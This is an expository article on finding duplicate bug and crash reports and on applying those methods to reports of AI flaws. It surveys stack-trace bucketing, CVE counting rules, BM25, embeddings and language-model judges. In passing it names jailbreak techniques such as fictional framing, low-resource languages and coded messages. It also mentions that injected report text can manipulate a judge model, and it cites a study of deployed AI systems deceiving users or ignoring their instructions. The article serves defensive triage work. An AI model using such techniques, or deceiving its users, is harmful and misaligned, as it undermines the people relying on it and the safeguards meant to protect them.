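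The text of two reports is the easiest thing to compare, but it is the least reliable sign that they describe the same flaw. *Understanding the Challenges of Bug Report Management* (Jahan, 2023) describes two reports about Firefox's mobile browser that shared only three keywords. One was about the toolbar hiding itself on pages too short to scroll, and the other was about the markers around selected text appearing too high on the screen. Developers marked them as duplicates because both problems came from an error in the toolbar. Jahan estimates that 19% to 23% of duplicates differ this much in wording, though the figure depends partly on using quartiles of a similarity score to separate similar pairs from dissimilar ones.

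Symptoms and triggers can mislead, because different flaws can share them and one flaw can have several. A text editor may crash on opening a file for many unrelated reasons, and the mistake that makes it crash on accented letters may also garble those letters in print. Cause and fix are better guides, and they usually agree, because a developer repairs a fault by changing the code that causes it. Software engineers have settled on these two, treating a shared cause as the ideal test and comparing fixes to check for it.

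### Grouping crashes by stack trace

A crash report doesn't include the cause of the crash, so the cause has to be inferred. Windows Error Reporting, a Microsoft service that collects crash reports from about a billion computers, infers it automatically. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes an *error*, a single event in which a program misbehaves, from a *bug*, the root cause in the code that produces one or more errors. The service sorts errors into groups called buckets. Ideally, each bucket would contain all the errors caused by one bug and no others.

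The user's computer first labels the crash with the program, the component that failed and the position of the failing instruction. If Microsoft needs more detail, its servers examine the stack trace and choose the function most likely to be at fault. The journal version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* explains that each function on the stack gets a priority from 0 to 5, and the servers choose the function with the highest priority. Basic routines for copying memory get 0 because they are never the root cause, core parts of Windows get 1, and most other code gets 4.

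Rules like these can *over-merge*, putting different bugs in one group, or *over-split*, spreading one bug across several. Raymond Chen's Microsoft column *Microspeak* (2020) gives examples of both. If a program passes every unexpected error through one conversion function, the system may attribute them all to that function and merge unrelated bugs. If the label includes something that keeps changing, such as the time, a bug that occurs tens of thousands of times a day can produce tens of thousands of groups with one crash each, all too small for the system to file a bug report.

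Over-splitting was the more common error at Microsoft. In an internal test version of Office 2010, the share of crash reports outside their bug's main bucket ranged from 7.7% for Outlook to 30.6% for PowerPoint. Glerum and colleagues worried less about over-merging because it tends to become obvious once developers fix the first bug in a bucket, when reports of the second keep coming and soon dominate. Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2026), whose newer grouping method, *GPTrace*, uses a language model, prefer fewer groups for a similar reason.

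This argument is weaker for AI flaws. Crash reports arrive automatically and in huge numbers, but a developer who wrongly closes the only report of a rare jailbreak may never get another. Developers should therefore keep the prompts from all reports closed as duplicates and rerun them after the fix.

Chen also describes "failure shift", in which a change to the system alters the label of an existing bug. Reports of the bug then go into a new bucket instead of the old one, and engineers search for a new fault that doesn't exist. An update that changes a model's phrasing could have the same effect on a tracker that groups reports by the wording of the model's answers.

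### Counting bugs by their fixes

Researchers need an independent count of the bugs to measure how often grouping rules go wrong. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues (2018) obtained one from the program's later repairs. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find ones that crash it, and researchers had often compared fuzzing tools by how many "unique" crashes they found. Klees and colleagues call the definition of a distinct bug "a subjective question with no easy answer", but they propose that two crashing inputs reveal the same bug if one minimal fix stops both crashes. A fix is minimal if it doesn't also repair some other bug.

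The team applied this test to 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that turns compiled C++ names back into readable ones. They built 812 later versions of the program, ran every input on every version, and looked for the change that stopped each crash. Nine fixes stopped almost all of the crashes.

| What counts as a distinct bug | Number found | Overcount |
|---|---|---|
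| A different path through the code | 57,044 | over 6,300 times |
| Different top three functions in the stack trace | 595 | 66 times |
| A different fix | 9 | |

Comparing paths, which is close to comparing triggers, treated almost every input as a new bug. Comparing stack traces worked far better but still counted one bug as 362. It also merged different bugs, because about 16% of the stack signatures appeared with more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both had signatures that other bugs shared, so a tool that kept one input per signature could have discarded both and missed the bug.

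Changing how much of the stack to compare doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a faulty function damages some text, a second function passes the text along, and a third crashes while printing it. Two features of the program use the faulty function. Comparing the top three functions correctly finds one bug. Comparing five includes functions from the two features, so the same bug is counted as two. Comparing two leaves out the faulty function, so the bug is merged with any other that damages text before printing. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, describes a scheme that computes two signatures for each crash, a coarse one from function names and a finer one that adds line numbers and the rest of the stack.

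Klees and colleagues took two precautions that matter for AI models. A crash can stop by accident, so they used tools that detect memory errors even when the program keeps running. They still set aside four inputs whose crashes had stopped after apparently unrelated changes. They also found one change that had imported a batch of repairs from another copy of the program. Counting it as a single fix would have merged several bugs, so they used the original repairs to split it by hand into five.

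### The CVE counting rule

Security researchers face the same question when they number vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known vulnerability an ID, so that people know they are discussing the same one. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), mostly software suppliers, assign these IDs. The current rule, in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), is: "CNAs SHOULD assign different CVE IDs to different, Independently Fixable Vulnerabilities." The CVE Program (2016) had proposed this test in a draft, to replace counting by type of vulnerability.

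Klees and colleagues looked at which failures a fix had stopped. A CNA instead asks whether a developer could fix one problem without the other, which it can judge before any fix exists. For example, a program might write past the end of its allotted memory only after a number grows too large to store. Under the rules, these two conditions count as one vulnerability.

In doubtful cases, the CNA should assign a single ID. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share an ID, but products should get separate IDs if they don't share the code or if the CNA can't tell whether they do. The rules let the CNA decide what "independently fixable" means and merge or split IDs later.

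A CNA must not refuse an ID solely because a product uses AI. But the rules also advise against treating the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific vulnerability. A safeguard classifier is a form of imperfect detection, so a jailbreak that only bypasses one would probably not qualify as a vulnerability.

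### Five cases from language models

The table applies each criterion to five cases in which a triager might suspect duplicates.

| Case | Text | Symptom | Trigger | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request in two languages | Different | Same | Debatable | Unknown | Depends on the repair |
| One technique, two harmful topics | Similar | Different | Same | Unknown | Depends on the repair |
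| Two techniques, one classifier stops both | Different | Same | Different | Unknown | Same |
| One technique, two developers' models | Same | Same | Same | Unknown | Different |
| 100 behaviours, one retraining run stops all | Different | Different | Different | Unknown | Same |

In the first case, two testers obtain the same forbidden instructions, one by asking in French and the other in Zulu. If the model answers this request in every language, its training on the topic probably has a gap and the language is incidental. If the model refuses when the triager retries the request in French and ten other languages, the problem is more likely to be its Zulu training, and other forbidden requests in Zulu may succeed too. The triager can investigate by trying more languages and requests, which takes less work than finding a cause in the model's weights.

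In the second case, two testers use the same fictional framing, one to get instructions for making a drug and the other to get a phishing email. Training the model to recognise the framing might stop both, but a classifier that detects dangerous chemistry would stop only the first. So the reports are duplicates for the team that trains the model but not for the team that runs the classifier.

Suppose one tester uses fiction and another uses a coded message to get the same instructions for a weapon. A classifier that screens the model's answers for weapons content blocks both, so they are one flaw by the shared-fix test. But the model still writes the instructions before the classifier catches them, and both techniques will work again wherever somebody runs the model without the classifier. Similarly, if the photo editor's developer made it restart instantly after every crash, users would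 see fewer crashes, but all the bugs would remain. To check whether the model still writes the instructions, the triager can run both prompts with the classifier turned off, much as Klees and colleagues looked for hidden memory errors.

When one technique works on two developers' models, the CVE approach would normally produce two records, because the models don't share weights. They might share a record if one were a modified copy of the other. Separate records make sense because each developer has to make its own repair. But the records should refer to each other, so that a developer who reads one learns that the technique also works on the other model.

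Someone could object that the two models share a flawed training method, even if they share no weights. In a similar case, the CVE rules assign one ID to all products that are vulnerable because they follow a specification that nobody can follow securely. Applying this rule to chatbots could produce a single record for the general fact that language models can be jailbroken, which would not help anyone trying to fix a model.

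The last case is the hardest for the shared-fix test. A developer retrains a model and finds that 100 reported behaviours have disappeared, including leaked addresses, bad medical advice and help with malware. Another 50 still occur, but less often. Taken literally, the test would count the first 100 as a single flaw and give no clear answer about the other 50. Klees and colleagues could divide their batch of repairs because programmers had written them separately, but a training run has no separate repairs to recover. The developer could leave out one group of training examples at a time and see which behaviours return, but each test would require another training run, and some groups of examples may work only in combination.

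### The argument for a shared fix

Despite these difficulties, there is a good argument for defining sameness by the fix.

1. The purpose of marking duplicates is to avoid doing the same repair twice.
2. Two reports need the same repair if one minimal fix stops both behaviours.
3. Nobody can yet identify the cause of a model's behaviour reliably enough to use it for routine triage.
4. Anyone with access to the model before and after a fix can test whether it stopped both behaviours, by rerunning both prompts enough times.
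5. So two reports describe the same flaw if one minimal fix stops both behaviours.

The first premise is right for engineers, but other people use the duplicate label too. A bounty programme needs it to decide whom to pay, and a safety team may count distinct flaws to see whether a model is improving. The third premise is fair for now. The fourth is true but of limited use, because triage comes before repair. Klees and colleagues had years of later fixes, while a triager has to predict what a future fix will do.

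The second premise is the weakest because it depends on each flaw having a definite minimal fix. Software bugs usually have one, but there are three reasons to doubt that model flaws do.

The photo editor's developer can change one line and list the features that use it, but training a model to fix a flaw adjusts many weights at once, and those weights also affect other behaviours. Two behaviours may therefore stop together without having a common cause. For example, the model may have become more likely to refuse everything. A triager can check for this by sending it harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. If it now refuses many of those too, its refusal of both reported prompts is weak evidence that they were the same flaw.

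Fixes also generalise only partly. Training against one jailbreak might reduce its success rate to 2% but a reworded version's only to 35%, when both started at 80%. Experiments can measure how well a fix for one jailbreak blocks others, but somebody has to decide how low a success rate must be before the flaw counts as fixed.

The most serious problem is that developers can make fixes as broad or narrow as they like. They could block one exact prompt, train the model against a technique, or use a classifier to block an entire topic. If two prompts count as different flaws whenever a developer could fix them separately, almost every wording is its own flaw, because a filter can block one exact string. Counting them as the same flaw whenever the actual fix stopped both means that a broad retraining run can merge unrelated flaws. Requiring a minimal fix doesn't help, because the smallest possible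 change is the filter for one exact prompt, which leaves the underlying weakness in place.

The shared-fix test therefore can't define sameness for models in general, but a narrower version is still useful. The developer can choose one repair method in advance, such as a fixed amount of training on examples of the reported jailbreak, and test how well a fix made from one report works on another.

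### Sameness as a matter of degree

One way to express the answer is as the share of the second behaviour that disappears:

transfer from A to B = 1 − (B's rate after fixing A ÷ B's rate before).

Suppose three jailbreaks each work 80% of the time. A is a short story in English, B is a short story in French, and C is a poem in French. The developer trains one copy of the model against A and another against B, with these invented results:

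| Fix made from | A's new rate | B's new rate | C's new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (English story) | 4% | 24% | 64% |
| B (French story) | 24% | 4% | 24% |

The transfer from A to B is 1 − 24/80, or 70%, and the transfer from B to C is also 70%, but the transfer from A to C is only 20%. If the developer treats a transfer of at least 50% as a match, A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C, so the relation is not *transitive*. All three would match at a threshold of 15%, and none would at 80%.

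Fixes can also transfer better in one direction than in the other. A fix for jailbreaks that use fiction in general might stop one that uses fairy tales, while a fix made only from fairy-tale jailbreaks might do little against those that use other fiction.

Grouping software reports by cause avoids this difficulty when each failure has a single cause. If A and B come from the same faulty line, and so do B and C, then all three come from that line. A bug tracker can therefore store a single "duplicate of" link for each report and let people follow it to the original.

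The same link causes errors with the three jailbreaks. Suppose the triager marks B as a duplicate of A and later marks C as a duplicate of B. The links now lead from C to A. The developer fixes A, confirms that A's prompt rarely works, and closes all three reports, even though C's prompt still works 64% of the time.

The triager could avoid such chains by comparing new reports only with originals, but then the number of flaws counted would depend on the order in which reports arrive. If B arrives first, A and C both match it, and the tracker shows one flaw. If A arrives first and B second, B becomes A's duplicate, C doesn't match A, and the tracker shows two flaws. If A and C both arrive before B, B matches two originals, but the tracker can record only one link. In a programme that pays only the first reporter of each flaw, C's finder would be paid in only some of these orders.

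### Incident variants

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, has tried to handle near-duplicates without treating them as identical. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) worried that editors would be overwhelmed if they had to investigate and classify every incident from the beginning. They give the example of a facial recognition system at a checkpoint that repeatedly misidentifies people, where each misidentification is a separate event. Chatbots and image generators can produce thousands of similar incidents.

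Their solution was the *variant*, an incident with the same causes as a known incident, similar harms and the same AI systems. A variant gets its own number after that of the original incident, so people can still cite the specific event. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, now ask only for "substantially similar" causes. This standard is more realistic, since *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, found that uncertainty about causes and technical details is unavoidable. But it also means that whether an incident counts as a variant is a matter of degree.

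The guide separates two situations that could both be labeled "duplicate". Two news articles about one misidentification are two reports of the same incident, while a second misidentification is a new incident and may be a variant. When editors can't tell whether an event already has a record, the guide tells them to keep the report and ask for a review. That seems safer for model flaws than the CVE Program's preference for a single ID, because a wrongly merged flaw may go unfixed.

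Variants solve only part of a developer's problem. They apply to harmful events, whereas many jailbreak reports describe something that has not yet harmed anyone. They also require the same AI system, so a technique that works on two companies' models would not produce variants of one incident. Because each variant belongs under one known incident, the order in which reports arrive can still affect the grouping.

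### Separate links for prompt, technique and behaviour

A tracker can avoid having to decide whether two reports are the same overall by storing the exact prompt, the technique and the resulting behaviour separately, and linking each report to others that share any of them.

The two reports that used fictional framing would share a technique but describe different behaviours. The French and Zulu requests would share a behaviour despite having different prompts, and the weapons reports would share a behaviour despite using different techniques. A report could have several technique labels, so the French poem could be grouped with other poems and with other French prompts. The team that trains the model could then look up every report that uses a technique, and the team that runs the classifier could look up every report of a behaviour.

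Each fix would have its own record. After each fix, the developer would rerun the linked prompts and store each prompt's reproduction rate from before and after. The retraining run that stopped 100 behaviours and weakened 50 would then be one fix linked to 150 reports, with a result for each, and the developer would not have to treat the reports as one flaw.

This arrangement moves some of the difficulty into choosing labels. Triagers still have to decide whether a poem is a kind of fiction and how broad "weapons instructions" should be, and they may disagree. New techniques will also require new labels, and triagers will sometimes have to relabel old reports. But mislabelling a report does less harm than wrongly merging it with another, because a mislabelled report stays open and its prompt remains in the tests.

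Even with separate links, deciding who gets paid or how many flaws the developer should announce requires a rule suited to each purpose. A bounty programme might pay for the first report of each new technique, and pay a smaller amount when a known technique produces a more dangerous behaviour. A safety team comparing two versions of a model could avoid counting flaws by running the same prompts on both and comparing how often each one fails.

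## Finding duplicate reports by their text and traces

Triagers can't reread thousands of older reports each time a new one arrives, so most duplicate finders work like a search engine. They take the new report as the query and return a ranked list of older reports.

Researchers have also tested tools on the simpler task of labelling a pair of reports "duplicate" or "different". This makes a tool look better than it is, because the tester decides how many non-matching pairs to include, whereas in practice the tool has to search the whole tracker for a match. *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared five research tools and made all of them rank possible duplicates, including two whose inventors had tested them only on pairs.

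If earlier triage has sorted the older reports into groups, the tool can rank the groups instead, usually by giving each group the score of its best-matching member. A new report can then join a group because it resembles one member, even if it differs from all the others, and this can start a misleading chain of duplicates.

### Matching words with BM25

A standard way to rank texts by their shared words is BM25, a formula from search-engine research in the 1990s. Every word that the two reports share adds to the score:

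contribution = weight × *f* × (*k* + 1) ÷ (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word appears in the older report, and *L* is that report's length divided by the average length. The constants *k* and *b* are usually about 1.2 and 0.75. With these values, a word that appears ten times counts only about twice as much as one that appears once, and a single match counts for less in a long report than in a short one.

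Rarer words get larger weights. If *n* of the tracker's *N* reports contain the word, then

weight = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 0.5)).

Suppose the photo editor's tracker holds 1,000 reports and a new one arrives with the title "Crash opening accented filename".

| Word | Older reports containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| crash | 200 | 1.6 |
| opening | 100 | 2.3 |
| filename | 20 | 3.9 |
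| accented | 4 | 5.4 |

If every older report has average length and uses each word at most once, each shared word adds its weight to the score. "Accented filename shows as question marks", which describes a display fault, shares two rare words with the new report and scores 9.3. "Accented letters missing from captions" scores 5.4, and "Crash opening very large panorama" scores 3.9. The true duplicate, "Editor dies on my French holiday folder", scores zero because it shares no words with the new title.

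### Adding product, component and version

REP, a tool from 2011, combines word matching with the fields that reporters fill in. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the score is a weighted sum of seven features:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₇*f*₇

Two features measure how well the texts match, using an extended BM25 that weights the title and description separately and also counts pairs of adjacent words. Three more compare the product, component and type of issue, and each equals 1 if the reports match on that field and 0 if they don't. The other two compare the priority and the version, and get smaller as the difference between the values grows.

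REP has 19 adjustable numbers, including the weights. Training uses sets of three old reports: a query, a known duplicate of the query and an unrelated report. It adjusts the numbers so that the duplicate tends to score higher than the unrelated report.

A report's text matters most for finding its duplicates. On reports about Eclipse, a programming tool, REP placed the true match among its first ten suggestions for 72.1% of duplicates. This fell to 57.3% when Zhang and colleagues blanked the descriptions and to 61.3% when they blanked the titles. Blanking the product, component or priority lowered the figure by at most three percentage points.

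### Matching meaning with embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists, even if they use different words. Tools usually compare two embeddings *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. A good embedding might match a report that an editor "dies" with one that says it crashed, and a report about French folder names with one about accents. But it might miss an exact error code that BM25 would match easily, so many recent tools use both.

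Siavash, Boult and Moin (2026), in *TianoForge*, combine the two lists with *reciprocal rank fusion*, which ignores the scores and uses only each report's position in each list:

fused score = 1 ÷ (60 + BM25 rank) + 1 ÷ (60 + embedding rank)

The table applies this to the four older reports, with invented embedding ranks.

| Older report | BM25 rank | Embedding rank | Fused score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
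| Accented filename shows as question marks | 1 | 2 | 0.0325 | 1 |
| Editor dies on my French holiday folder | 4 | 1 | 0.0320 | 2 |
| Accented letters missing from captions | 2 | 4 | 0.0318 | 3 |
| Crash opening very large panorama | 3 | 3 | 0.0317 | 4 |

The true duplicate rises from last place to second, where a reader would see it. Fusion helps less in a full tracker. A report that ranked 400th by words and first by meaning would rank below every report in the top 47 of both lists.

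Fusing BM25 with embeddings also did well on the related task of finding the code change that resolved a bug report. It had the highest recall of the search methods that *Think Harder and Don't Overlook Your Options* (2026) compared.

### How often the true match reaches the top

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark from reports filed between 2018 and 2020 in six projects: Eclipse, Mozilla, Hadoop, Spark, Kibana and VSCode. The tools were trained on reports from the first two years and searched for the duplicates filed in the third. Duplicates made up between 2.7% and 10.4% of reports, depending on the project.

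Zhang and colleagues first checked whether results on older data still held. Much of the earlier work had relied on reports from 1998 to 2014, all from projects that used the tracker Bugzilla. They ran three tools on Eclipse and Mozilla reports from 2012–2014 and again on reports from 2018–2020, and the results differed significantly in five of six comparisons. Results also differed between Bugzilla and the trackers Jira and GitHub. Using a report's fields as first submitted, rather than after developers had corrected them, made little difference. This is good for triage because a new report's fields are still uncorrected.

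On the new benchmark, REP beat four neural-network tools on most projects, although some of those tools were nearly a decade newer. Its recall at 10 was on average 22.3% higher than that of SABD, a neural network from 2020 that compares two reports word by word. SABD did best on VSCode, one of the two largest projects, probably because it had more examples to learn from. Even Bugzilla's built-in text search beat two of the neural networks on every project.

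The best tool for each project put the true match among its first five suggestions for only 40% to 60% of duplicates. That may still save a lot of work, but a triager who finds nothing in the top five can't conclude that the report is new. The measurements also leave out duplicates that nobody had marked. Zhang and colleagues found that at least 94.5% of the marked duplicates they checked on GitHub were real, but they did not look for unmarked ones.

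*Does deep learning improve the performance of duplicate bug report detection?* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion about neural networks. Earlier studies had found that deep learning helped tools label pairs of reports as duplicates or not, but this paper found that deep learning alone did not beat classic word matching on the more realistic task of ranking possible matches. Combining the two improved on the classic methods by a median of about 7% to 11% in mean average precision, a score that is higher when true matches are nearer the top. Zhang and colleagues had likewise found that each weaker tool caught some duplicates that REP missed.

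These networks predate today's large language models, so the studies are poor evidence about current embeddings. They give more support for requiring a new tool to beat BM25 or REP on recent reports before anyone adopts it.

Duplicates that share little wording remain the hardest to find. Jahan collected 92,854 reports and tested BM25, a topic model and a neural network on similarly and differently worded duplicates. All three did worse on the differently worded ones, which also often lacked important information such as the steps to reproduce the fault. A better embedding can match "dies" with "crashes", but it can't recover steps that the reporter never wrote down. For these reports, asking the reporter for the missing information may help more than improving the search.

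### Asking a language model to judge a shortlist

A language model can compare two reports much more thoroughly than a similarity score can, but running it on every pair takes a lot of computation. Recent systems first discard most pairs using methods that need less computation, then use the model to compare the rest.

The best results come from Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, a test of how well AI coding agents find bugs. To score the agents, the researchers had to decide when an agent's finding described a bug already on their list. They computed six signals for each pair: how far the line numbers overlap, how similar the descriptions are, how similar the descriptions and code are together, and how many words, identifiers and function calls the pair shares. For the last three signals, rarer terms count for more:

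overlap = total weight of shared terms ÷ total weight of all terms in either finding

weight = ln((*n* + 1) ÷ (*d* + 1)) + 1

Here *n* is the number of findings, and *d* is the number that contain the term. A pair goes to the language model if any one signal passes its threshold. The researchers chose the thresholds to keep all 217 duplicates in a set of 3,770 pairs while letting through as few other pairs as possible. On new pairs from 20 projects, the filter kept 472 of 474 duplicates.

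The model then predicts whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also fix the other. Paina and colleagues tested the whole method on 307 findings with 67 matches that experts had validated. The filter kept only 2.7% of the 17,177 pairs formed from those findings, including all 67 matches. Over five runs, the model's precision averaged 98.8% and its recall 97.6%. All its errors were on three pairs where people could reasonably disagree about whether one fix was enough.

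The result is impressive, but the task was easier than matching users' complaints. AI agents had written most of the findings in a fixed format, with a file name, line numbers and a piece of code. Only one of the six signals relies on the written description alone.

TianoForge, the system that combines BM25 with embeddings, works on user reports about EDK II, an open-source firmware project. It sends the five best candidates to a language model, with instructions to answer "not a duplicate" when in doubt. Siavash and colleagues tried ten models on 75 reports containing two known pairs of duplicates. Most models found one pair, and three did so without false alarms. Most models raised more false alarms when they were also shown examples of duplicates from the project's previous tracker.

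Two pairs are far too few to measure recall, and the researchers found both by checking reports that the models had flagged. Any duplicate that every model missed would therefore be absent from the answer key. The experiment is better evidence of how rarely the models raise false alarms than of how many duplicates they find.

### A million pairs

Suppose a developer receives 200 new AI flaw reports and has 5,000 old ones. Comparing every new report with every old one means checking 1,000,000 pairs. Suppose also that 40 of the new reports each have one true match, and that a tool finds 90% of these matches and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other pairs.

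| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True matches | 40 | 36 |
| Other pairs | 999,960 | about 1,000 |

Only 3.5% of the 1,036 or so flagged pairs are real duplicates, even though the tool classifies 99.9% of all pairs correctly. For half of the flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.004%.

The same problem affects how far PROBE's precision would carry over. In that test, one pair in 256 was a match, compared with one in 25,000 here. If the judge wrongly matched the same share of non-matching pairs, it would produce about 46 false matches alongside 39 true ones, and its precision would fall from 98.8% to about 46%. The actual number of false matches would depend on how many old reports closely resembled the new ones without matching them.

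A ranked shortlist reduces false alarms by reducing the number of comparisons. If the tool keeps five candidates for each new report, the judge compares 1,000 pairs. If recall at 5 is 60%, the high end of what Zhang and colleagues found, those pairs include 24 of the 40 matches. A judge that misses 5% of matches and wrongly accepts 1% of other pairs would then flag about 23 true matches and 10 false ones. Its false-alarm rate is ten times that of the tool in the table, but it produces about a hundredth as many false alarms.

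The judge cannot recover the 16 matches outside the shortlist, however good it is. A looser filter would keep more of them. If PROBE's filter let through the same 2.7% of pairs, the judge would have to assess 27,000. That would cost roughly $150 at the price Paina and colleagues paid, about half a cent per pair. For reports of severe flaws, missing a match would be worse than spending that much.

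### Ranking crashes by their stack traces

Automatic crash reports often contain almost no prose, so tools have to compare their stack traces. These reports are also duplicates much more often than written reports are. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 72% of crash reports for IntelliJ, a family of programming tools, were duplicates.

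GPTrace, from Herter and colleagues, uses embeddings to group crashes. For each crash, it embeds the full stack trace, a shortened trace without the functions' arguments, and the report from a tool that detects memory errors. It scales the three resulting vectors to the same length and adds them together. A clustering algorithm then groups crashes whose combined vectors are close together, and the number of bugs doesn't have to be specified in advance.

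The researchers tested GPTrace on more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 50 known bugs in 14 programs. They scored the groupings with an F-measure, which falls when different bugs are merged into one group or one bug is split across several. GPTrace averaged 94 out of 100. A method that grouped only crashes with identical simplified traces averaged 76, mainly because it split bugs into too many groups. It made 121 groups for one program with a single bug, while GPTrace made one. GPTrace did worst on xmllint, a tool for checking structured text files, where it made 22 groups for 8 bugs. Crashes in xmllint produced long traces that barely differed between bugs.

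Al Mamun and colleagues built dedupT, which ranks groups of earlier crashes for each new crash. They further trained a general embedding model on pairs of stack traces, so that traces of the same bug moved closer together and traces of different bugs moved apart. They measured the rankings partly by *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 ÷ (position of the correct group). A tool scores 1 if the correct group always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

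On crashes from NetBeans, another programming tool, dedupT scored 0.771. TraceSim, an older method that aligns two traces function by function, scored 0.700. Without the extra training, dedupT scored 0.687, so a general embedding model did no better than TraceSim.

The researchers also tried a set-up with no training on stack traces. An OpenAI embedding model retrieved 20 candidates, and the language model GPT-4o reordered them. On crashes from Ubuntu, this put the right group first for 43% of reports, compared with 74% for dedupT. The comparison is weak evidence against language models in general, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. The embeddings alone never put the right group first, which suggests a problem with the set-up.

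### How long a person needs to confirm a match

Recall doesn't measure how much time a ranking saves, so Al Mamun and colleagues measured that too. The first author examined the rankings that dedupT and TraceSim produced for the same 100 Eclipse crashes. A program showed the groups in each ranking one at a time, up to the tenth, and hid which tool had produced the ranking. It also alternated which tool's ranking came first, since the author would recognise a crash the second time.

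| | dedupT | TraceSim |
|---|---|---|
| Right group ranked first | 75 | 59 |
| Groups accepted as matches | 93 | 84 |
| Accepted groups that were right | 89 | 77 |
| Total time | 120 minutes | 172 minutes |

The better ranking led to more correct matches in 30% less time. But the only judge had helped build dedupT, and other developers might work at a different speed or accept different matches.

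The experiment also left out the most common case in many trackers, a report with no match, because all 100 crashes had a true match. With dedupT, the author needed 46 seconds on average when the right group came first but almost four minutes when it was missing from the top ten. A new flaw has no right group, so its triager would always read to the end of the list. At almost four minutes each, the 160 new reports without a match in the earlier example would take more than ten hours.

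A tool can reduce this work by showing no list when its best candidate scores poorly. Al Mamun and colleagues found that a duplicate's best candidate scored higher than a new crash's best candidate about 89% to 93% of the time, depending on the project. A cut-off would therefore save time but hide some true matches.

### Applying these methods to AI flaw reports

No published study appears to measure how well any of these methods finds duplicates among AI flaw reports. The closest work is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which collected posts on X that showed AI systems deceiving users or ignoring their instructions. The researchers grouped the posts with embeddings, merged groups that involved the same product and type of action within 60 days, and reviewed the results by hand. This reduced 895 reports to 698 incidents.

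That work shows the approach is practical, but the researchers relied on spot checks, which can't show how many duplicates they missed. They also had to decide whether two posts described the same event, which is easier than deciding whether two events have the same cause. A 60-day limit makes sense for an event that people discuss and then forget, but it would be a mistake for a jailbreak, which somebody may rediscover a year later.

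Without direct evidence, the best guide is how closely each part of an AI flaw report resembles the material that researchers have tested.

**The reporter's description** is ordinary prose about unwanted behaviour, much like a bug report, so BM25 fused with embeddings is a reasonable starting point. It will probably have the same weaknesses as it does on bug reports. Zhang and colleagues found that some duplicates missed by the best tools had very short descriptions because the reporter had relied on a screenshot. Jailbreak reporters often send screenshots or recordings, so a triager may need to extract the text before searching.

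**Structured fields.** Matching fields added little even to REP, and AI reports have less to match, since most forms record only the model's name. The forms also classify flaws in incompatible ways. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, three of the 12 systems used no classification, and only Anthropic's and Mozilla's classified the tactics behind a flaw, so a search by technique would usually have to rely on the text.

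**Pasted prompts and outputs.** Word matching can be seriously misleading on this text. Suppose a tracker of 5,000 reports contains the earlier pair, which used one fictional framing for a drug recipe and a phishing email, and a third report that asks for the same recipe in code. "Story" might appear in 1,000 reports and "character" in 800, while the drug's name appears in only 5. BM25 would give the two framing words a combined weight of 3.4 and the drug's name 6.8. For the fictional drug report, it would therefore rank the request in code above the phishing report, which uses the same technique. The model's answers make this worse, because they are long and almost entirely about the topic.

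General-purpose embeddings probably have a similar bias, since what a text is about is a large part of its meaning. This bias is useful when searching for drug recipes but not when searching for a technique. The tool should at least score the description, prompt and output separately, as REP does with titles and descriptions. Zhang and colleagues found that the tools they tested handled code and logs badly, partly because the tools treated both as ordinary prose.

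**Action logs.** A misbehaving AI agent's log lists the tools it used, in order, and can partly serve as a stack trace. Removing file names and addresses from the log, much as GPTrace removes function arguments, would make two runs of the same attack look more alike.

The faulty function is usually near the top of a stack trace. Al Mamun and colleagues cite a study of bugs that were fixed by changing a function in the trace. In that study, about 90% of the fixes involved one of the top ten entries. In an AI agent's action log, the cause can be much further from the failure. An agent may read a malicious web page at step 3 and leak a file at step 40, so the last ten steps might not include the cause. The same attack can also produce a different sequence of actions each time, and an ordinary chatbot jailbreak may have no action log.

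PROBE's language-model judge made errors only on pairs of reports where people could disagree about whether one fix would solve both problems. Such pairs were rare for software bugs but may be the usual case for model flaws, because whether one fix solves both depends on which repair the developer chooses. It would be safer to have the judge suggest separate links for reports that share a technique and reports that share a behaviour.

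Flaw reports can also manipulate the judge, because it is a language model and the reports contain text that somebody wrote to manipulate one. The judge may also refuse to read them. In a separate part of PROBE, where models checked whether reported bugs were real, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards. A triage team would need to test for both problems before letting a judge close any report.

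Methods that learn from past duplicates need more examples than most AI developers are likely to have. Zhang and colleagues had more than 35,000 duplicate pairs to train on for Mozilla, while Google received only about 140 AI reports in the first year of its programme. One person can remember most of that many reports and hardly needs a search tool. REP, a simple trained ranking, did well even on Hadoop with 328 training pairs, so this kind of method may become practical long before a neural network does.

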